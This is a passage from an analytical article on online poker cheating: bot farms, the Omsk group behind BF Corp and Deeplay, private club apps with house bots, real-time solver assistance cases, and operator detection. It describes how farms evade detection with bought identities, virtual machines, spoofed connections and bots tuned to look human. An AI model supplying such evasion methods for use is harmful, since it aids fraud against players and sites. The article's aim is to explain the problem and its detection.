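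These figures cover only the hands in the sample, so the true volume was probably higher. Even so, the number of accounts is a misleading measure of how much bots play. Someone might use thousands of accounts to collect new-customer bonuses, or so that each ban does little damage. This would also make each account harder to identify. After 1,500 hands, the share of hands an account plays voluntarily is still uncertain by about one percentage point, and rarer situations have hardly come up. An analyst then has to rely more on fixed habits such as bet sizes, or study many accounts as a group.

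The analyst's figures imply that an average hand had about 6.3 players, of whom 4.6 were bots and 1.7 were people. With so few people at the table, it is hard for the bots to make money. In a hypothetical tournament, 73 bots and 27 people each pay $10 towards the prizes and a $1 fee to the site. The bots pay $803 in total, so they have to win $803 of the $1,000 in prizes to break even. That leaves $197 for the people, who paid $297 and therefore lose a third of their money. If the bots play no better than the people, the bots lose a combined $73 on average. With the full 60% cashback, the bots would break even if the people lost about a fifth of what they paid.

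Weak players can lose at that rate in cheap tournaments, so the bots may well have made a profit. Or they may have lost money at the tables while their owners profited from cashback or promotions. An independent group with a hundred good accounts could have done well even if the 12,000 lost money overall. Mullan's account of the analysis gives no figure for the bots' winnings. Tournament hand histories record chips, which don't convert directly into dollars, so the analyst would also need each tournament's entry fees and prizes to calculate the winnings.

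The hands also can't show who ran the bots. Identical play at 11,469 accounts suggests that they shared a program, but one group could have run them all, or a developer could have sold the program to hundreds of customers, as Shanky did. QQPK can check device records, deposits and withdrawals that outsiders can't see, so the promised comparison with its server records would be valuable. It would be more convincing if someone independent of the site carried it out, as the forum members had asked.

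### One player's reports to WPT Global

In the WPT Global case of June 2025, a Two Plus Two member called bob19123 identified more than 130 suspected bot accounts over four months and repeatedly sent evidence to the site's security team. According to Poker Academy, the site banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. The bans support much of his list, though WPT Global didn't tell him how many accounts it had banned.

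WPT Global paid him an "integrity reward" of about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 for 130 accounts. It did not refund his own losses, and he published his story after months of delay. If he spent an hour a week on the investigation, he earned about $30 an hour, and less if he spent more time. A good player would usually earn more by avoiding the suspected bots and telling nobody. If players don't report what they know about bots, operators lose an almost free way to detect them.

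A WPT Global representative, posting as Jack, confirmed that the site had banned bots. He also accused the tracking program Hand2Note of working with Deeplay, which he called a bot farm, to collect hands and train bots. Whether or not he was right about Hand2Note, a large collection of hands can help players find bots, but it can also help a bot's builder find opponents' mistakes. Deadspin, by contrast, worried that GGPoker's software ban would leave few people outside the operators able to examine the data.

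### The $10 million allegation at ACR Poker

In 2024, TylerRM alleged that 368 bot accounts had won nearly $10 million at ACR Poker, an average of about $27,000 each. The site's own list from 2019 makes that average believable, since most of the accounts on it had each won at least $25,000. The list doesn't show that all 368 accounts were bots, or that TylerRM added up their winnings correctly.

The network had cleared more than half of the accounts. If the cleared accounts had won about as much on average as the rest, the rest would have won less than $5 million. But the rest could have won nearly all of the $10 million or almost none of it. In his reply, Phil Nagy, the network's chief executive, also described new measures, including a larger data science team and a ban on virtual machines, which let one computer run as if it were several.

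A total like TylerRM's can depend heavily on how the analyst chooses the accounts. Suppose 1,000 unrelated people, who would each break even after rake in the long run, play 30,000 hands each at $1/$2. Luck alone will put about half of them ahead, by an average of roughly $2,800. An analyst who treated winning as a sign of a bot and counted only those 500 people would report $1.4 million in winnings, even though the 1,000 players broke even as a group.

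It is much safer to choose the accounts by how they play and only then add up their results, including those of the losing accounts. This can measure a bot's win rate more precisely than its owner could from one account. If forty accounts run the same program at separate cash tables and play 50,000 hands each, the standard error of their combined win rate is about 0.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), compared with 4.5 for a single account. An edge of 2 bb/100 would then be fairly clear. The owner's net profit would still be uncertain, because hand histories don't record rakeback, payments to people who lent their names, or money the site seized.

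When Chris Moneymaker issued a challenge to run a bot on the site for 5,000 hands, the professional Doug Polk joked, "Also, please stop after 5k hands… please." According to Pokerrrr, Polk also doubted that most players cared about occasionally losing to bots, as long as they were enjoying themselves. If he is right, a bot's owner has less to fear from the recreational players who lose the money than from the few regulars who keep databases of hands.

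## Bot companies and the private poker club apps

Regulars who keep databases can catch a bot that plays the same way on dozens of accounts, so anyone who wants to live off bots for years has to know what those regulars and the sites look for. The best-known group to try this began among students in the Siberian city of Omsk. The journalist Kit Chellel spent a year investigating the group for a *Bloomberg Businessweek* feature published in September 2024. He also described it on the Bloomberg podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* and in a PokerNews interview, *Behind the Curtain*.

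### From a dormitory to Bot Farm Corporation

The students started by playing poker themselves. They borrowed money from their parents and staked friends, putting up the money in return for a cut of the winnings. According to an excerpt from Chellel's feature on Longreads, they practised with dried pasta as chips, and only the winner got a meal. A university lecturer gave them unofficial lessons in probability, and others taught them game theory. Within a year or two, about 50 students were coming to the dormitory each evening to play through the night against opponents who saw only a pseudonym and a cartoon picture.

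Staking gave the organisers a share in far more hands than they could play alone. The group increased that number further by writing a bot, which they called "the brain", that could play thousands of games a day, compared with perhaps a few hundred for a person.

In 2012 and 2013 they entered the brain in an international contest for poker programs, presumably the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta. The brain was probably one of the best poker programs in the world, but beating other programs doesn't show that it was "unbeatable", as the podcast calls such bots. The best human players could still beat the best programs at two-player no-limit hold'em, and Carnegie Mellon's Claudico lost to professionals at that game in 2015. The brain's owners didn't need to beat the best players, since they could choose weaker opponents.

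At first the group ran a small bot farm with friends. They then franchised the brain to partners, who ran their own farms and paid the group part of their winnings. Poker players came to call the enterprise Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp. Other bot groups merged with it, professional players contributed expertise, and outside investors put in money. By the time Chellel met its founders, it had a personnel department and was recruiting mathematics, physics and economics students from leading Russian universities.

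A franchise can bring in a lot of money if there are enough seats. Suppose a partner runs ten accounts like the one in the worked month, each making $5,625 a month at six $0.50/$1 tables, and pays the developers 40% of the winnings. The developers would get $22,500 a month, and twenty such partners would bring them $450,000. Those 200 accounts would need 1,200 seats at once, which is more than half the number of cash-game players on PokerStars at a typical moment in 2025. A franchise of this size would have to spread across many sites and stakes, and it would still risk seating its own bots against each other.

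Sites began using technology to remove bots after customers complained, and the group's programmers looked for ways around it. Eventually the group dropped the franchise and sold the bot to anyone who wanted it. Chellel didn't explain why. One possible reason is that a seller gets paid even if a site bans the customer the next day, while a franchisor earns nothing from a banned partner. Selling also removes a reason to limit the number of copies, since the developer no longer depends on a share of winnings, which shrinks when too many copies crowd into the same games.

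Michael Bowling argued, about Shanky's bots, that anyone with a winning program would use it instead of selling it. The founders complicate that argument because they used their program successfully and also sold it. They seem to have started selling only after they had used it for years and sites had got better at catching it, so the sale is weak evidence about how well the bot played.

Chellel told PokerNews that nearly unbeatable poker software is no longer hard to get. The difficult part, he said, is making a bot that "wins just enough and looks like a human". If he is right, the group deliberately gave up some winnings to keep its accounts. An account that wins 10 bb/100 and lasts a month earns less than one that wins 3 bb/100 and lasts four months, if the second can find tables to play at. Accounts that last four months also have to be replaced under new identities only a quarter as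 often.

### How much of the story rests on the founders' word

After refusing interviews for months, three of the founders met Chellel in Yerevan, Armenia. The war made it impractical for him to go to Russia or for them to travel to most of Europe. They told him they wanted a more public role and hoped to become "the solution rather than the problem", so they had a reason to present themselves as brilliant and reformed.

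The contest results can be checked, but the stories about the dormitory, the mergers and the franchise rest largely on what the founders and other insiders told Chellel. So does the claim, reported by PokerNews, that people were using the software profitably on every major poker site by 2012. Chellel gave no profit figure for the group in either interview. Investors, partners, bot sales and winnings at the tables could each have supplied a large part of the money that paid its staff for years.

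A single session reveals little about whether an opponent is a bot, as one anecdote in the podcast shows. About ten years earlier, a serious Russian professional known as Feruell had lost roughly $20,000 in a few hundred hands on PokerStars to a player he considered a loudmouth. He suspected a bot, and Chellel leaves open whether he was right. Chellel doesn't give the stakes, but at $50/$100 the loss would be 200 big blinds. Over 300 hands, luck alone typically moves a result by about 170 big blinds, so a player would lose that much to an equally good opponent about one time in eight.

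Chellel put poker sites' revenue at about $3 billion a year and the bets placed at $100 billion or more. Revenue is the more useful figure for estimating how much a bot could win, because the betting total counts the same money many times. By the earlier estimate, with revenue of $3 billion, a group with a bot at one table in a hundred would make about $3 million to $6 million a year.

### The leak of 2020

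Leaked data from another bot farm shows figures of a similar size. In August 2020, someone released 44 gigabytes of data on part of its operations. According to SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, the files recorded 60,000 sessions on 50 poker sites, $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in rakeback. The article doesn't say who ran the farm or connect it to BF Corp.

The farm won $50 a session on average and collected another $11 in rakeback. Rakeback therefore made up about 18% of its income, if the $3 million doesn't already include it. The bots mostly played for blinds from $0.05/$0.10 to $1/$2, and their win rate depends on how many hands they played in a session:

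| Hands in a session | Win rate if all play was at $0.50/$1 (bb/100) | Win rate if all play was at $1/$2 (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3,600 (eight hours at six tables) | 1.4 | 0.7 |

At $0.05/$0.10, $50 is 500 big blinds, and a bot would have to win 14 bb/100 to make that much even over 3,600 hands, so most of the money probably came from the higher stakes in this range.

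If each account played one session every working day, 60,000 sessions would be a year's play for 240 accounts. Each would have earned about $12,500 that year from its opponents and $2,800 from rakeback. The account in the worked month would win $67,500 a year, more than five times that $12,500. If a session instead means a sitting at a single table, which is possible, the farm had fewer accounts and each earned more.

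Divided equally among 50 sites, the $3 million in winnings comes to $60,000 each. A security team that found its site's part of the operation would have had no way to tell how large the whole was. The sites also profited from the rake the bots paid. If they returned 30% of it, the bots paid $2.25 million and the sites kept almost $1.6 million. If they returned 50%, the sites kept $675,000, the same amount they gave back.

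The farm's operators bought identities from willing people, complete with passport photographs, proof of address and bank statements. For each identity, they set up a virtual machine and made its internet connection appear to be near that person's home. They loaded it with a poker program and payment details and opened an account. An employee came in each day to start the bots, take screenshots and make sure the bots were working, which fits the regular office hours in the data.

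If one employee looked after ten accounts, the 60,000 sessions took 24 person-years of work. The recorded income comes to about $153,000 per person-year, before subtracting wages, the cost of identities and computers, and any balances that sites confiscated. That would be a very good business in a city with low wages and an ordinary one in San Francisco. Chellel similarly said that Russia produces so many bots because it has plenty of people with technical training and fewer well-paid jobs for them than California does.

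SEON credits these numbers to VIP-Grinders, the affiliate site that also publishes Patrickson's guide, and uses them to advertise its own fraud-detection software. SEON isn't careful on every point in the article, where it also states that casinos won't offer sign-up bonuses for poker, though many do. Still, neither company had an obvious reason to invent the split between winnings and rakeback. The leak also remains better evidence of a farm's income than the total a site refunds, because it records money the farm earned across sites before anyone caught it.

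### How money moves through a private club

Since the mid-2010s, much of the demand for bots has come from apps such as PPPoker, PokerBros and ClubGG, which host private clubs. The app company runs the software and deals the cards. It generally treats the chips as play money, but the clubs give them a cash value outside the app.

A new player usually joins through an agent, who recruits players for a club in return for part of the rake they pay. For example, the player sends the agent $500 by bank transfer, e-wallet or cryptocurrency, and the club credits the player's account with 500 chips. If the player loses 200 chips and wants to stop, the club takes back the remaining 300 and the agent sends the player $300. Some agents give credit to players they trust and settle at the end of the week.

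A single club may not have enough members to keep a table going, so clubs join unions, which put their members in the same games. In a hypothetical week, members of one club, South, lose $10,000, and members of another, North, win $8,000 after rake. The other $2,000 is rake, paid equally by the two clubs' members. South collects $10,000 from its losers, keeps $1,000 in rake and sends $9,000 to North. North pays its winners $8,000 and keeps $1,000 in rake. Real clubs also pay the app, the union and their agents.

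Suppose North's winners are all bots. North has made $1,000 from them, and they won their money from people North's owner has never met. South's owner has also made $1,000, but South's members have $10,000 less to play with next week. North's owner has much less reason than South's to ask whether the winners are human, yet South's owner depends on North or the union to find out.

A player who loses to a bot in a club has little chance of getting the money back. Americas Cardroom could refund players in 2019 because it held its customers' balances. The company behind a club app can close an account and delete its chips, but the dollars are with clubs and agents, sometimes in other countries. If an agent disappears, the player's chips may be worth nothing, and a gambling regulator is unlikely to help with a game it never licensed.

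These arrangements suit bots because clubs attract recreational players, often through friends, and a club owner with a few hundred members can't afford the security staff of a large site. The club owner may notice a strange pattern only because another member complains. But a club owner can refuse to pay a winner on suspicion alone, which licensed operators in France may not do. A bot's owner therefore has to trust the agent as much as any other player does, and the larger the balance grows, the more the agent gains by not paying it.

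### Bots that the club invites

Chellel found that some clubs were inviting bots in. People who open an app and see empty tables tend to leave, and a club often has too few members online to fill a game. "Liquidity bots" take the spare seats so the game can start.

In 2020, BF Corp's founders set up Deeplay, which supplies bots to operators and has offices in Novosibirsk and St Petersburg. PokerNews reports that online clubs were its main customers for such bots and that the bots pass for real-money players. Chellel was convinced that new poker sites also used them, since a new site can take months to fill its tables, but he didn't name any.

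The company describes the product openly, though in vaguer terms. Deeplay's web page *International team of developers, designers and solution architects* advertises "robot animators" for poker, bridge, mahjong and the Russian card game preference. According to the page, the robots "create action" and attract users, and non-professional players lose less and stay in the game longer. The page doesn't mention whether those players know which opponents are robots. It is good evidence that Deeplay sells the service, because the company had no reason to invent a product that many poker players would regard as cheating, though it doesn't show that non-professional players actually lose less.

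A club owner who supplies the bots has different interests from an outsider who sneaks them in. Imagine three people and three bots at a $0.50/$1 table that deals 75 hands an hour, where each seat pays an average of 10 bb/100 in rake. Each person stops after losing $150, so the three lose $450 between them:

| Who owns the bots | Each bot's result before rake (bb/100) | Each person's loss per hour | Hours until the people stop | Club gets | Outsider gets |
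|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | wins 15 | $18.75 | 8 | $360 | $90 |
| The club | wins 10 | $15.00 | 10 | $450 | nothing |
| The club | breaks even | $7.50 | 20 | $450 | nothing |
| The club | loses 5 | $3.75 | 40 | $450 | nothing |

When the club owns the bots, it keeps the rake they pay and also collects whatever the people lose. Bots can therefore lose chips to people and still make money for the club, as long as the people pay more in rake than they win from the bots. People get four times as many hours for their $150 in the last row as in the second.

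The outsider's bots earn a respectable 5 bb/100 after rake, but the club makes four times as much from the table as the outsider does. A club owner who discovers such bots might reasonably leave them alone, particularly if the game wouldn't run without them. The outsider has a strong incentive to win as fast as possible, because another bot may take the same $450 first.

The club in this example pays for its bots by the hour, which favours bots that win quickly. At an invented price of $1 per bot per hour, the three bots cost $30 in the second row and $120 in the last. Gentle bots are worth the extra $90 only if people who lose slowly deposit again or if a busy table brings in other customers. Deeplay's sales pitch depends on this. PokerNews describes operators adjusting the bots' win rates so that people win enough to keep playing but still lose in the long run. That description is less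 flattering than Deeplay's, but it is consistent with the same arithmetic.

A program for this purpose hardly needs to be superhuman, since almost any competent bot can break even against recreational players before rake. It has to look human and follow instructions about how much to win, while the income comes from the club's control of the game. A club that runs several bots at one table could also let them share their cards, as WinHoldEm's customers did, and members could not easily find out.

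### What the group has done since 2024

The founders told Chellel that they wanted to build games that use an algorithm to match people with opponents of similar ability. He compared it to a tennis club, where a newcomer starts in the lowest league. One founder denied that they had spoiled poker, saying they were playing "a capitalism game" whose rules others had written.

Matching would take money away from professionals and from bots that play to win. In the earlier example of a six-seat table, two recreational players lost $150 each in an evening and the operator took $120 in rake. In a game of six equally weak players, each loses $20 on average and the operator still gets its $120. The two recreational players would each keep $130 more for other evenings, and the operator would collect rake on much of that too. The founders' proposal would therefore benefit operators, who are Deeplay's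 customers, at least as much as it would benefit beginners.

Deeplay was still hiring in 2026. In a Russian job advert online by June, it sought a senior fraud analyst to find unusual and abusive behaviour. The analyst would join a group of more than ten data scientists, engineers and specialists, working remotely or in Omsk, Novosibirsk or St Petersburg. The advert describes Deeplay as a maker of systems for "intellectual games" and doesn't mention bots.

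A company that supplies house bots could need such a team to keep other people's bots from beating its own. The advert would also fit a company selling fraud detection to operators, or one using the work to learn how its own bots might be caught. WPT Global still regarded Deeplay as a bot farm in 2025, when its representative made the accusation about Hand2Note that Poker Academy reported.

### Sellers' claims and the missing cases

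Smaller sellers now offer bots both to the people who run poker clubs and to those who want to play against them. PokerBotrix advertises packages for club owners and agents as well as ready-made bot farms for their opponents, so someone who buys a bot farm may end up at a table with bots the same company sold to a club owner or agent.

PokerBotAI, another seller, suggests in its post *AI Bots in Private Poker Clubs* that three bots can make $1,000 to $5,000 a month. That is advertising, and a seller can pick its best customer's best month or make up the number. Even so, the claim comes to only about $330 to $1,700 a bot, well below the $5,625 in the worked month, and a seller is unlikely to understate what its product earns.

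The same seller estimates that software is perhaps 20% of the work of running a farm and says the rest is accounts, devices, servers, disguised internet connections and monitoring. Beginners fail, according to the seller, because they run ten bots before they can keep two going for a week. The 20% figure is a slogan, but the list of tasks closely matches the daily work of the leaked farm's employees.

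Private clubs are popular in Asia and Latin America, but there appears to be no public case from either region of someone tracing a bot's winnings through a club to its owner. The best-documented Asian case involves QQPK, a poker site with its own licence and cashier rather than a private club. Players could investigate it because they collected millions of hands from its tables. A member of a private club sees only a few games, complains to an owner who may have hired the bots, and has no published refunds or court records to consult.

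The lack of cases therefore doesn't mean that bots are rare in these clubs or earn little. An outsider's bot could win for years without anyone publishing a figure, and a house bot's winnings would be hidden in the club's accounts. There is also no good evidence that bots secretly earn fortunes in these clubs. Each club has a limited number of members with a limited amount to lose, and the app, the union, the agents and the club's owner all take a share before the bot's owner gets paid.

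## Real-time assistance cases among human players

A strong player who consults a solver during a hand plays under their own name and needs none of the bought identities or office staff of a bot farm. They may already have years of good results, which make further winning look natural. They need help only with the decisions they find hard.

### What a solver adds to a good player

Good professionals already know which starting hands to play, so they gain little from help before the shared cards are dealt. Later rounds are harder because they involve too many situations for anyone to memorise. The first three shared cards can come in 22,100 combinations, or 1,755 if suits are treated as interchangeable, and the right mix of bets and checks also depends on the stacks and the earlier betting. Players learn the general pattern but misjudge the rarer cases, often in the last round, when the pot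 is largest.

Late in a tournament, players also have to work out what their chips are worth in prize money. Suppose three players have equal stacks and the prizes are $500, $300 and $200, so each wins $333 on average. If one of them risks everything against another and loses, they get $200. If they win, they hold two-thirds of the chips against one remaining opponent, and their average prize is ⅔ × 500 + ⅓ × 300 = $433. They therefore need to win 57% of the time, rather than 50%, to break even. With more players and unequal stacks, people have to estimate the break-even point, which software can calculate.

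A solver may need minutes to work out a new situation, but a player usually has only seconds to act. DeepStack used a neural network to reduce this delay. A simpler method is to solve common situations in advance and store the solutions, so the player only has to look up the right one. But each solution is based on particular stack and bet sizes, so the player has to judge how to adapt it when an opponent bets a different amount.

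The player still has to find a table with weak opponents, leave when those opponents leave, and notice when an opponent's mistakes make it worth departing from the solver's answer. When the operator asks for documents or an explanation, a real person can supply them.

Suppose someone plays four tables for 120 hours a month, or 36,000 hands, and assistance adds two big blinds per 100 hands (2 bb/100) to their win rate. That is worth 720 big blinds a month:

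| Stake | Extra profit per month | Extra profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50/$1 | $720 | $8,640 |
| $5/$10 | $7,200 | $86,400 |
| $50/$100 | $72,000 | $864,000 |

None of the known cases provides a measurement of the edge from real-time assistance (RTA). Card Player wrote that this edge can add up to "millions of dollars each year" in high-stakes games. Assuming an edge of 2 big blinds per 100 hands (2 bb/100), a player would have to play full-time at about $200/$400 to gain that much, and games at those stakes are scarce. Because of luck, even a player using RTA would need more than nine years of full-time play to measure the benefit reliably.

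### Fedor Kruse and GGPoker's bans of 2020

In September 2020, former roommates of Fedor Kruse, a German professional who streamed his play, accused him of using RTA. They alleged that he played on one computer and ran solvers on another, according to Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats*. *Fedor Holz*, a reposted news article mostly about Kruse despite its title, adds that Kruse looked up situations solved in advance.

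The roommates also published chat messages. In one, Kruse warned a roommate that the regulars would destroy him if he played without the "dream machine", according to *Fedor Kruse*, another reposted article. In others, he said he wanted to play $1/$2 games without it. If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that he used the setup, though they don't show how much he won with it.

According to *Full Tilt Poker Scandal*, also a repost, Kruse had gone from $0.50/$1 to games as large as $200/$400 in less than a year. *GGPoker Responds to Cheating Scandal With Bans and Warnings* (2020) puts his winnings with the machine at $90,000, which is only 225 big blinds at $200/$400. Over 1,000 hands at those stakes, luck alone typically moves a result by more than 300 big blinds. The rise in stakes is more suspicious than the amount he won, but an ambitious player on a lucky run can also move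 up quickly.

GGPoker, whose network had hosted many of these games, announced that it had improved its detection and found a small group of RTA users. Card Player reported that the site banned 40 accounts, warned another 40, and confiscated nearly $1.2 million, which it returned to the victims. GGPoker didn't name any of the players, so its announcement doesn't confirm the allegations against Kruse.

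The seizures average about $30,000 per banned account, more than ten times the average refund per bot account at 888poker or partypoker. The banned players probably played for higher stakes and so kept larger balances. Those balances don't show how much the players had made from RTA.

### The accusations of 2022

In April 2022 the professional Alex Foxen publicly accused Ali Imsirovic, Card Player's 2021 Player of the Year, of using RTA and playing on more than one account. Foxen said he was certain but published no proof. Justin Bonomo, another leading professional, supported Foxen and said he had lost more than $1 million in games with the players GGPoker had banned. Bonomo had not seen the evidence but had heard that the offences ranged from consulting starting-hand charts to full collusion among players who were also using RTA.

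If he was right, GGPoker's 40 bans were for very different amounts of help. He could have lost some of the $1 million to the same people in fair games, so the total doesn't measure what they gained by cheating.

In June 2023 Imsirovic admitted in a video to multi-accounting and said GGPoker had seized $320,000 from him, according to Card Player. He had reportedly not played on the site since the 2020 bans. If the $320,000 was part of the $1.2 million seized then, he accounted for more than a quarter of the total, and the other 39 players lost an average of about $22,600 each. His admission doesn't establish that RTA earned him anything, because playing on several accounts can itself be profitable when opponents don't know whom they are facing.

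Players also accused Jake Schindler, who had just won $3.2 million at a live tournament in Cyprus. The PokerGO Tour, a series of expensive live tournaments, banned both men in 2022. They could still enter the World Series of Poker (WSOP), where Schindler won a $50,000 tournament that summer and Imsirovic won prizes in two events in 2024. In early 2025 a club in Houston removed Imsirovic from a $1,500 tournament and refunded his entry fee.

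A third accusation came from Martin Zamani, who exposed a bot farm four years later. He alleged that his former backer, Bryn Kenney, had told him to use RTA and to take over other players' accounts during tournaments, which is called ghosting. Doug Polk, who interviewed Zamani on his podcast, said Kenney's lawyers had threatened him with legal action over it. In October 2026, Kenney sued GGPoker, claiming that it owed him $5 million and had backed out of a deal to give him a share of the company (Chaffin, 2026, *Poker Pro Bryn Kenney Sues GGPoker, Alleging Reneged Deal*).

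Another professional, Dan Cates, admitted to ghosting after an opponent accused him in 2020. He said the practice was rampant on the sites that ran those games, which may be true, though he had an interest in saying so.

### The Michigan suspension

In October 2024 Kevin Ruscitti, WSOP Online's 2023 Player of the Year for Michigan, won a $500 online tournament and its bracelet. The site suspended his account days later. Other Michigan players had been collecting evidence against him for weeks, according to PokerNews' *WSOP Suspends Michigan Online POY Following Bracelet Win as Pros Allege RTA*. They used GTO Wizard's Fair Play Check, which lets anyone see whether a user looked up a particular situation around the time it arose.

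Ryan Hiller, one of the accusers, said Ruscitti usually acted at once but sometimes paused for 30 seconds before making an unusually large bet. These hands often matched a solution that someone had looked up. Another accuser, Mario Arribas, alleged that Ruscitti had told a friend he used GTO Wizard while playing. Ruscitti denied using RTA and told PokerNews that the matches were false positives. Card Player reported that he also denied using GTO Wizard at all.

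The public evidence is too weak to settle the question. The professional Matt Berkey pointed out that some of the published checks were not consistent with RTA use. Cherish Andrews, who finished second to Ruscitti in the bracelet event, checked hands from it and found no matches. The accusers also chose which hands to check. If one hand in 50 matched by coincidence, 200 checks would produce about four matches, which could look damning if the other 196 results were left out.

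*WSOP Online Addresses RTA Concerns* (Richards, 2024) reports that WSOP Online asked players not to "rush to judgment". Ruscitti expected to get his account back after he submitted identity documents. Neither article reports a finding against him or any seizure of money.

### Closed accounts and cleared ambassadors

GGPoker closed 31 accounts in March 2025 after working directly with GTO Wizard. The two companies could compare their records, so the case rests on better evidence than a set of checks chosen by rival players. But GGPoker again named nobody, and the reports don't include the stakes or the money involved. GGPoker's rules forbid charts of any kind during play, so some of the 31 may have had much less help than a solver provides.

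Fedor Holz, a professional player who represents GGPoker on integrity issues, said the site planned to ban these players from the WSOP as well. GGPoker's owner had agreed in 2024 to buy the WSOP for $500 million, so one company could enforce a ban at both. WSOP officials declined to comment, and *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* found no official announcement of the policy.

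ACR Poker investigated two of its sponsored players around the same time. Nacho Barbero had posted a photo that appeared to show GTO Wizard output during an online session. He said he was using it to coach other people on a call. An old screenshot showed Ebony Kenney with a chart open during a January 2024 tournament, and she said she had looked at it only between hands.

ACR cleared both. It concluded that "at no point" had Barbero used RTA to help himself or anyone else during live hands, according to *Internal Investigation Finds No RTA Use from ACR Poker Pro Nacho Barbero*. The site had an interest in protecting its representatives, and many players found its explanations unconvincing. But a picture of a solver on a player's screen doesn't show whether the player used it to choose an action.

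### Coaching at the GGMillion$ final table

Ren Lin, a professional who represented GGPoker, admitted to helping another player at the final table of the GGMillion$, a weekly $10,300 tournament on the site, in October 2025. The player, known as RealOA, shared his screen with Lin, took his advice and won the tournament. This counted as RTA even without a solver.

The case came to light because RealOA thanked Lin for "the coaching" in a group chat that included the third-place finisher, Buzzcut, who then published screenshots and a timeline. According to Buzzcut, Lin apologised by phone but claimed that 90% of players at such final tables get the same kind of help. Lin had an incentive to make his conduct seem normal, so his claim is weak evidence for the figure, though it suggests that he didn't consider such help unusual.

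Lin also apologised publicly and said he had received no money. He said RealOA had returned most of the roughly $346,900 prize, according to Particle.news's *GGPoker Ambassador Ren Lin Disqualified From WSOP Cyprus After Admitting Real-Time Coaching*.

The advice was probably worth much less than the prize. RealOA had already reached the final table, and after Buzzcut finished third, the tournament lasted only two more hands. If first place pays $80,000 more than second, for example, advice that raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 53% is worth $2,400 on average. That is still a lot for a few minutes' help, and far more than it could be worth at a $0.50/$1 table.

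GGPoker banned RealOA for life. The WSOP removed Lin from a $5,300 live tournament in Cyprus while he was still playing, and GGPoker and the WSOP both suspended him indefinitely. The suspensions ended at the WSOP Paradise festival. WPT Global then hired him as an ambassador. Card Player reported that some existing WPT Global ambassadors resigned in protest, calling their roles "untenable".

### The ACR case of September 2026

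The superuser attack on about 30 high-stakes players, which reached ACR in September 2026, was not a case of real-time assistance. ACR's network contacted customers whose computers had software capable of remote access, and found no breach of its own systems. On 6 October, ACR Poker said compensation would depend on an investigation. By the end of the month, it had refused refunds (Conneller, 2026, *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M*).

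If the $4 million figure is right, the known targets lost more than $130,000 each on average. One victim estimated that he lost $60,000 in 15 minutes. In that time, the assisted player in the example above would play 75 hands and gain an extra $150 at $50/$100 stakes.

### Higher stakes, fewer hours and a name to lose

The RTA cases differ a great deal in how firmly anyone has established what happened:

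| Case | Status | Money reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse, 2020 | Alleged by roommates | $90,000 won | None confirmed |
| 40 GGPoker accounts, 2020 | Found by the operator | Nearly $1.2 million seized | Accounts banned |
| Imsirovic, 2022 | RTA alleged, multi-accounting admitted | $320,000 seized | PokerGO Tour ban |
| Schindler, 2022 | Alleged | None | PokerGO Tour ban |
| Bryn Kenney, 2022 | Alleged | None | None confirmed |
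| Ruscitti, 2024 | Alleged and denied | None | Account suspended during an investigation |
| 31 GGPoker accounts, 2025 | Found by the operator | Not published | Accounts closed, live ban proposed |
| Barbero and Ebony Kenney, 2025 | Alleged, then cleared by ACR | None | None |
| RealOA and Ren Lin, 2025 | Lin admitted advising | About $346,900 won, most of it returned | Life ban for RealOA, temporary suspension for Lin |

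These sums are good evidence that people have used RTA in games played for large amounts of money, but they don't measure how much RTA added to a player's winnings. Measuring that would require comparing the same player's results with and without RTA, over far more hands than anyone has published.

The best-known players in these cases were also very good without a computer. Lin has won over $14 million in live tournaments since 2023, before subtracting entry fees, and Imsirovic and Schindler have both been Player of the Year. Live results aren't a perfect test of unaided skill, since players can sometimes get advice between hands. At the 2024 WSOP Main Event, the winner, Jonathan Tamayo, often consulted friends who had a laptop, though Card Player noted that it wasn't clear what the screen showed. Still, these players would probably have won a lot of money online without RTA.

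An assisted player can probably earn more per account than a bot. In the $5/$10 example, assistance adds $7,200 a month, while the bot in the worked month makes $5,625 in total at $0.50/$1, and the person plays only a third as many hands. A bot could play $5/$10 too, but an unknown account that wins steadily there attracts attention, while a known professional is expected to win.

However, a person can play only so many hours, while the bot's owner can add accounts. Ten bots at $0.50/$1 would make $56,250 a month. The assisted player would have to find enough games at about $40/$80 to gain that much from the same improvement.

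A known player also risks future income. Suppose a professional earns $150,000 a year without RTA and expects to lose five years of that income, $750,000, if exposed. If RTA adds $86,400 a year at $5/$10, using it is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 12% a year. Someone with no reputation and little poker income could accept a much higher risk.

Exposure has had much milder consequences than that for some players. GGPoker did not name the players behind its 40 bans, so most of them could keep playing on other sites. In 2022, Foxen and the professional Chance Kornuth called for an industry-wide blacklist. Without one, each operator decides whom to admit, and a player one site has just suspended can still be valuable to a competitor, as Lin was to WPT Global.

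## How operators detect and obstruct automated and assisted play

The industry has no blacklist, so each operator has to find the bots and assisted players among its own customers. It can check customers' documents and payments, the programs on their computers, how they click and how they play their hands. It can also change its games so that cheats earn less, which doesn't require identifying anyone.

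### Documents and payments

Identity checks are meant to stop a banned customer from opening another account. WPT Global may ask for an identity document, proof of address and proof of deposit, according to *Recommended VPN for Global Internet Access*, a reposted guide to the site. Operators can also look for accounts that share a bank card or an internet connection.

These checks work reasonably well against one person who opens ten accounts, but much less well against a bot farm that pays ten people for their identities. Real documents show that a customer exists, but not who is playing, and the farm in the 2020 leak had bought nearly everything WPT Global asks for.

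Buying identities costs money, though, so the checks can make bots unprofitable in the smallest games. Suppose each account costs $400 to set up and loses a $200 balance when the site bans it. The account in the worked month, which makes $5,625 at $0.50/$1, recovers that $600 in about three days of play. At $0.05/$0.10, the same win rate takes more than a month. If the operator bans bots after two weeks on average, they would lose money in the smaller game but remain profitable in the larger one.

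Payment records can also help operators after a theft. Walsh (2026), in *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident*, reports that GGPoker traced a superuser's money to a cryptocurrency wallet. The site asked Coinbase, the exchange where it believed the money had gone, to restrict the account.

### Programs on the player's computer

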